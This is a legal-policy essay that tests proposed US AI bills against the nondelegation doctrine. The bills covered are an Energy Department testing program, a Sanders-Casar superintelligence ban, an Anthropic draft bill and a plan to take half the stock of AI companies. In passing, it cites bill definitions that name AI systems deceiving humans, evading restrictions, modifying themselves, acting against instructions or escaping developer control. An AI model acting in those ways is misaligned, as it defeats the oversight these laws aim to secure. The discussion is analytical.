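| Type of measure | Regulates | Prohibits and regulates | Regulates | Transfers ownership |

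### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no floor debate on it.

The bill covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Developers are covered as soon as they take steps to start a training run that large. They would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and, if the energy secretary asked, hand over anything "necessary to carry out the program". That could mean the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least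 $1 million a day.

The company's managers would still run it. The department could not even veto new models, because a developer that joined the program and handed over what the secretary requested could release its model however badly the model did in the tests. A court would probably reject the argument that a company isn't participating if it ignores the program's containment protocols, because the bill calls those protocols "recommended" and the major questions doctrine makes courts reluctant to read a licensing power into a word like "participate".

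The bill would require the program to develop "options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Senator Blackburn's draft uses the same wording on nationalization. The secretary would also have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

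S. 2938 calls for a plan but does not grant the power to carry it out. If the secretary recommended taking over every developer whose model could copy itself onto other computers, Congress would still have to pass a statute authorizing the takeover before anyone could act. A president who seized a company based on the bill would be in roughly Truman's position when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

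Congress could change that with a short amendment, such as "the Secretary may carry out any option developed under this section". The secretary would then write the list of possible measures and choose from it, with little guidance beyond the words "preventing or managing" superintelligence. That would look much like the industry codes in *Schechter*.

The bill's strongest provision on delegation is its rule for changing the threshold. The secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Both houses must pass the resolution, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto, so Congress itself would set the new definition. Even Justice Gorsuch would have little reason to object. The drawback is that training could become much more efficient before Congress acted.

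The power to demand weights is the weakest part of the bill, though it would probably survive a legal challenge. The word "necessary" meaningfully limits this power because the program has a fairly definite purpose, to test systems and report on their risks. The secretary could not demand a model's weights to run it for the army. But the bill has no rule on how long the department may keep the weights, who else may use them, or what happens to the copies when the program ends after seven years.

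Some of the definitions in S. 2938 are very broad, which does little harm in a bill about testing. An "adverse AI incident" includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. Under S. 2938, the worst result is that the department collects some useless data. If Congress used the same definition as the trigger in a takeover statute, the president could take over nearly any developer at any time.

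### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. MeriTalk gives September 3 as the date of introduction, but the press release Sanders' office issued that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced "forthcoming legislation". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that they introduced it on a Wednesday, which was September 23. The same day, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered". The bill is now H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate.

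The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan, it defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, defined it more broadly, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably meet that definition already, since mathematics, programming and translation make up a fairly broad range. It is less clear whether they beat people at *most* tasks.

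This ban raises almost no delegation problem, because Congress would prohibit the system itself and the ban would apply without any decision by the president or the new department. The better objection is that the ban is too vague, since due process requires a criminal law to tell people what it forbids. The sponsors' summary compares the maximum sentence, 20 years in prison, with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison supports the view that Congress can outlaw a dangerous technology outright, but it does less to defend the definition, because engineers can agree on what a nuclear weapon is much more easily than on what counts as most human tasks.

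The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen quotes the definition in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It covers a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers by getting around restrictions, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

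Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the systems that frontier developers use today. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first trait. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Another complaint is that criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

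He is right that the list is very broad, but a law can be too broad without delegating anything. If Congress bans six traits and nothing else, it has made the choice itself, even if the choice is unwise. Whether the bill delegates that choice depends on whether the six traits are the whole list or only examples. If they were only examples, the department could decide that good long-term memory "could lead to" superintelligence, and a developer would have trouble proving otherwise. Hughes dismissed a similar prediction in *Schechter* as an opinion. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that the term "means only" the listed traits.

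#### The pause and the threshold

The pause would apply to advanced AI. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

Congress would impose the pause, but the president would have a lot of influence over when it ended. A president who disliked the AI industry could leave senior jobs in the department empty and prolong the pause for years. One who liked the industry could fill them quickly and approve a minimal set of rules. The end of the pause would depend on the executive's own hiring and rulemaking, whereas the laws in *The Brig Aurora* and *Field v. Clark* were triggered by the actions of foreign governments. A fixed end date, which Congress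 could vote to extend, would solve most of this problem.

Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, makes the stronger claim that the department's secretary would have "total authority to define 'advanced' AI", with a threshold that can move as the technology advances. This is wrong about the initial threshold, which the sponsors set at 10^25 operations. It may be partly right about later changes, but Wilkins doesn't quote the provision or name any criteria for adjusting the number.

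Whether Congress could let the secretary change the threshold would depend on the criteria it set for doing so. An instruction to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps covering equally capable systems, would be close to the air-quality law upheld in *Whitman*. If efficiency had doubled, the secretary could justify lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 operations, and a developer could challenge the measurements behind the change. If the secretary could instead pick any number he or she thought appropriate, a developer would have no basis for challenging it.

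#### Charters for developers

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The sponsors' early summary gives the purpose of the rules as "safe and secure development and deployment of AI".

This part of the bill is its weakest on delegation. The department would write rules for a whole industry and decide who may work in it, and Gorsuch thinks that kind of power needs detailed instructions. "Safe and secure" has no settled meaning for AI models, so the phrase alone would do little to limit the secretary.

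A court that followed Justice Kagan's approach in *Consumers' Research* would probably find more guidance in the rest of the bill. The list of precursor traits shows what kind of danger the sponsors had in mind. On that reading, the department could refuse to approve a model that helps people design a pathogen, but not one whose only danger is to accountants' jobs. This would very likely save the charter system under the present test. Congress could make the system more secure by requiring the department to approve a model unless it finds one of the listed traits or a comparable danger that the statute describes.

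The charter could also make it harder for AI companies to challenge federal control, which the sponsors may not have intended. In *Fahey*, the savings association could not keep a federal charter while attacking one of its conditions. If Congress later made federal conservatorship a condition of an AI charter, the government might argue that a company holding the charter could not challenge that condition. But the comparison would be shaky, because the savings association had sought a benefit, while an AI company would need the charter just to stay in business.

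The bill's powers fall short of a takeover. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence. Wilkins adds that developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. These powers are intrusive, and a company might prefer a conservator to having to destroy its best model. But the power to supervise the removal of a hacking ability does not include the power to replace the chief executive or order a new model for the military. The bill's "corporate death penalty" presumably means shutting a company down, which is also different from running it.

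Most of the public argument about the bill concerns policy questions that a judge deciding a delegation case would not have to settle. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because it would give up medical and economic benefits (ITIF, 2026).

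The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, so its sponsors may get a chance to rewrite it. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Schlangen notes that the present bill uses the phrase only once and does not define it. A shorter bill would raise few delegation problems if Congress defined the banned activity, but a ban on "recursive self-improvement, as defined by the Secretary" would leave the bill's most important decision to the Secretary.

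### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. The government would have to make its case to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

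Anthropic told Politico that the draft represents a framework it published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. It also named four kinds of catastrophic risk. Politico's account of the blocking power lists three of them but omits AI that speeds up AI development, which is the first trait on Sanders and Casar's list.

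The draft is easily the safest of the three regulatory proposals under the nondelegation doctrine. It describes the harm, its size and its possible sources, and it allows only one kind of response, which a judge would have to approve first. Its figures would also actually limit the government, unlike the $5 trillion cap Kagan imagined. If the evidence showed that a model might help attackers kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage, the court would have to refuse the government's request, even though either harm alone would be a disaster.

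The draft sets numerical thresholds for how severe a harm must be, but uses only the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" for how likely it must be, which leaves the required probability uncertain. A one percent chance of 10,000 deaths next month comes to 100 expected deaths, twice the threshold, but a judge might not call such an unlikely event imminent. Under *Touby* and *Whitman*, this uncertainty would probably not invalidate the law, but it would matter a great deal to a government lawyer trying to stop a model.

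Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Their role appears to comply with the private nondelegation doctrine because a court, not the evaluator, would decide whether to block the model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but, oddly, the clock would start only when they finished their assessment. An evaluator who noticed the danger on the first day of a sixty-day assessment could wait about two months before reporting it.

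Critics have mostly attacked the draft for giving the government too little power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House proposal, and argues that it may make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. This worry has a good legal basis, because once Congress has said when the government may block a model, judges will be less willing to find a broader blocking power in an older law. A president who blocked a model on weaker evidence than Congress required might fall into Justice Jackson's third category, where presidential authority is weakest. The draft also does not appear to let the government stop training or take the weights, so those powers would have to come from another legal source.

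Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days, after criticism from safety advocates, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft. The revision's effect on delegation depends on whether and how it changes the test for blocking a model. A lower casualty figure would give the government more power without making the law any less definite. Replacing the figures with a phrase such as "serious risk to the public" would give a court a much vaguer test to apply.

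### Half of the stock

In a *New York Times* article on June 1, 2026, Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of the largest AI companies. He calls this a 50 percent "ownership tax", according to a critical column in Townhall. Another critical article, Whittington's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI*, identifies the legislation as the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Sanders argues that developers built their models from the books, art, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should share the resulting wealth.

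Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that Sanders's plan would violate the Fifth Amendment. He writes that stock is private property, and that taking half of somebody's business is still a taking, for which the government must pay. One reply is that the plan is a tax, as Sanders calls it, and the government does not normally compensate people for the taxes it collects. Somin's objection seems strong, but it would be just as strong however detailed the law was, because it concerns what the government owes the shareholders, not who made the decision.

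The plan does very well on delegation. If Congress named the companies, fixed the share at 50 percent and set a date, officials would have little to do except record the new owner. The plan would satisfy even Gorsuch's argument that Congress must set the rate of a tax. It would also fit Justice Thomas's theory, because Congress itself would make the rule that takes away private property.

Congress would still have to specify what "50 percent" means. If the shareholders of a company with 100 million shares handed over half of them, the government would own 50 percent of the company. But if the company issued new shares equal to 50 percent of the existing ones, the government would own 50 million out of 150 million, or only a third. The company would have to issue 100 million new shares to give the government half. A law that left the method to the Treasury would let officials choose between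 taking a third of the company and taking half.

The larger gap would concern how the government votes its shares. Half the voting stock is enough to block any decision that needs a majority, and would often be enough to choose the directors, since some of the other shareholders never vote. The president could then have the managers replaced, and research priorities changed through the new ones, without any statute that mentions control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalization for much the same reason, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

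A developer that challenged those votes under the nondelegation doctrine would have a difficult case, because the shares would be public property and the government would be using the ordinary rights of a shareholder rather than making rules for private people. Even Gorsuch accepts that officials may fill in the details of managing public forests. But Congress would have decided only who owns the shares, leaving open whether the government should use them to slow the company down, speed it up or simply collect dividends. Congress could settle that by taking nonvoting shares or by listing the questions on which the fund may vote.
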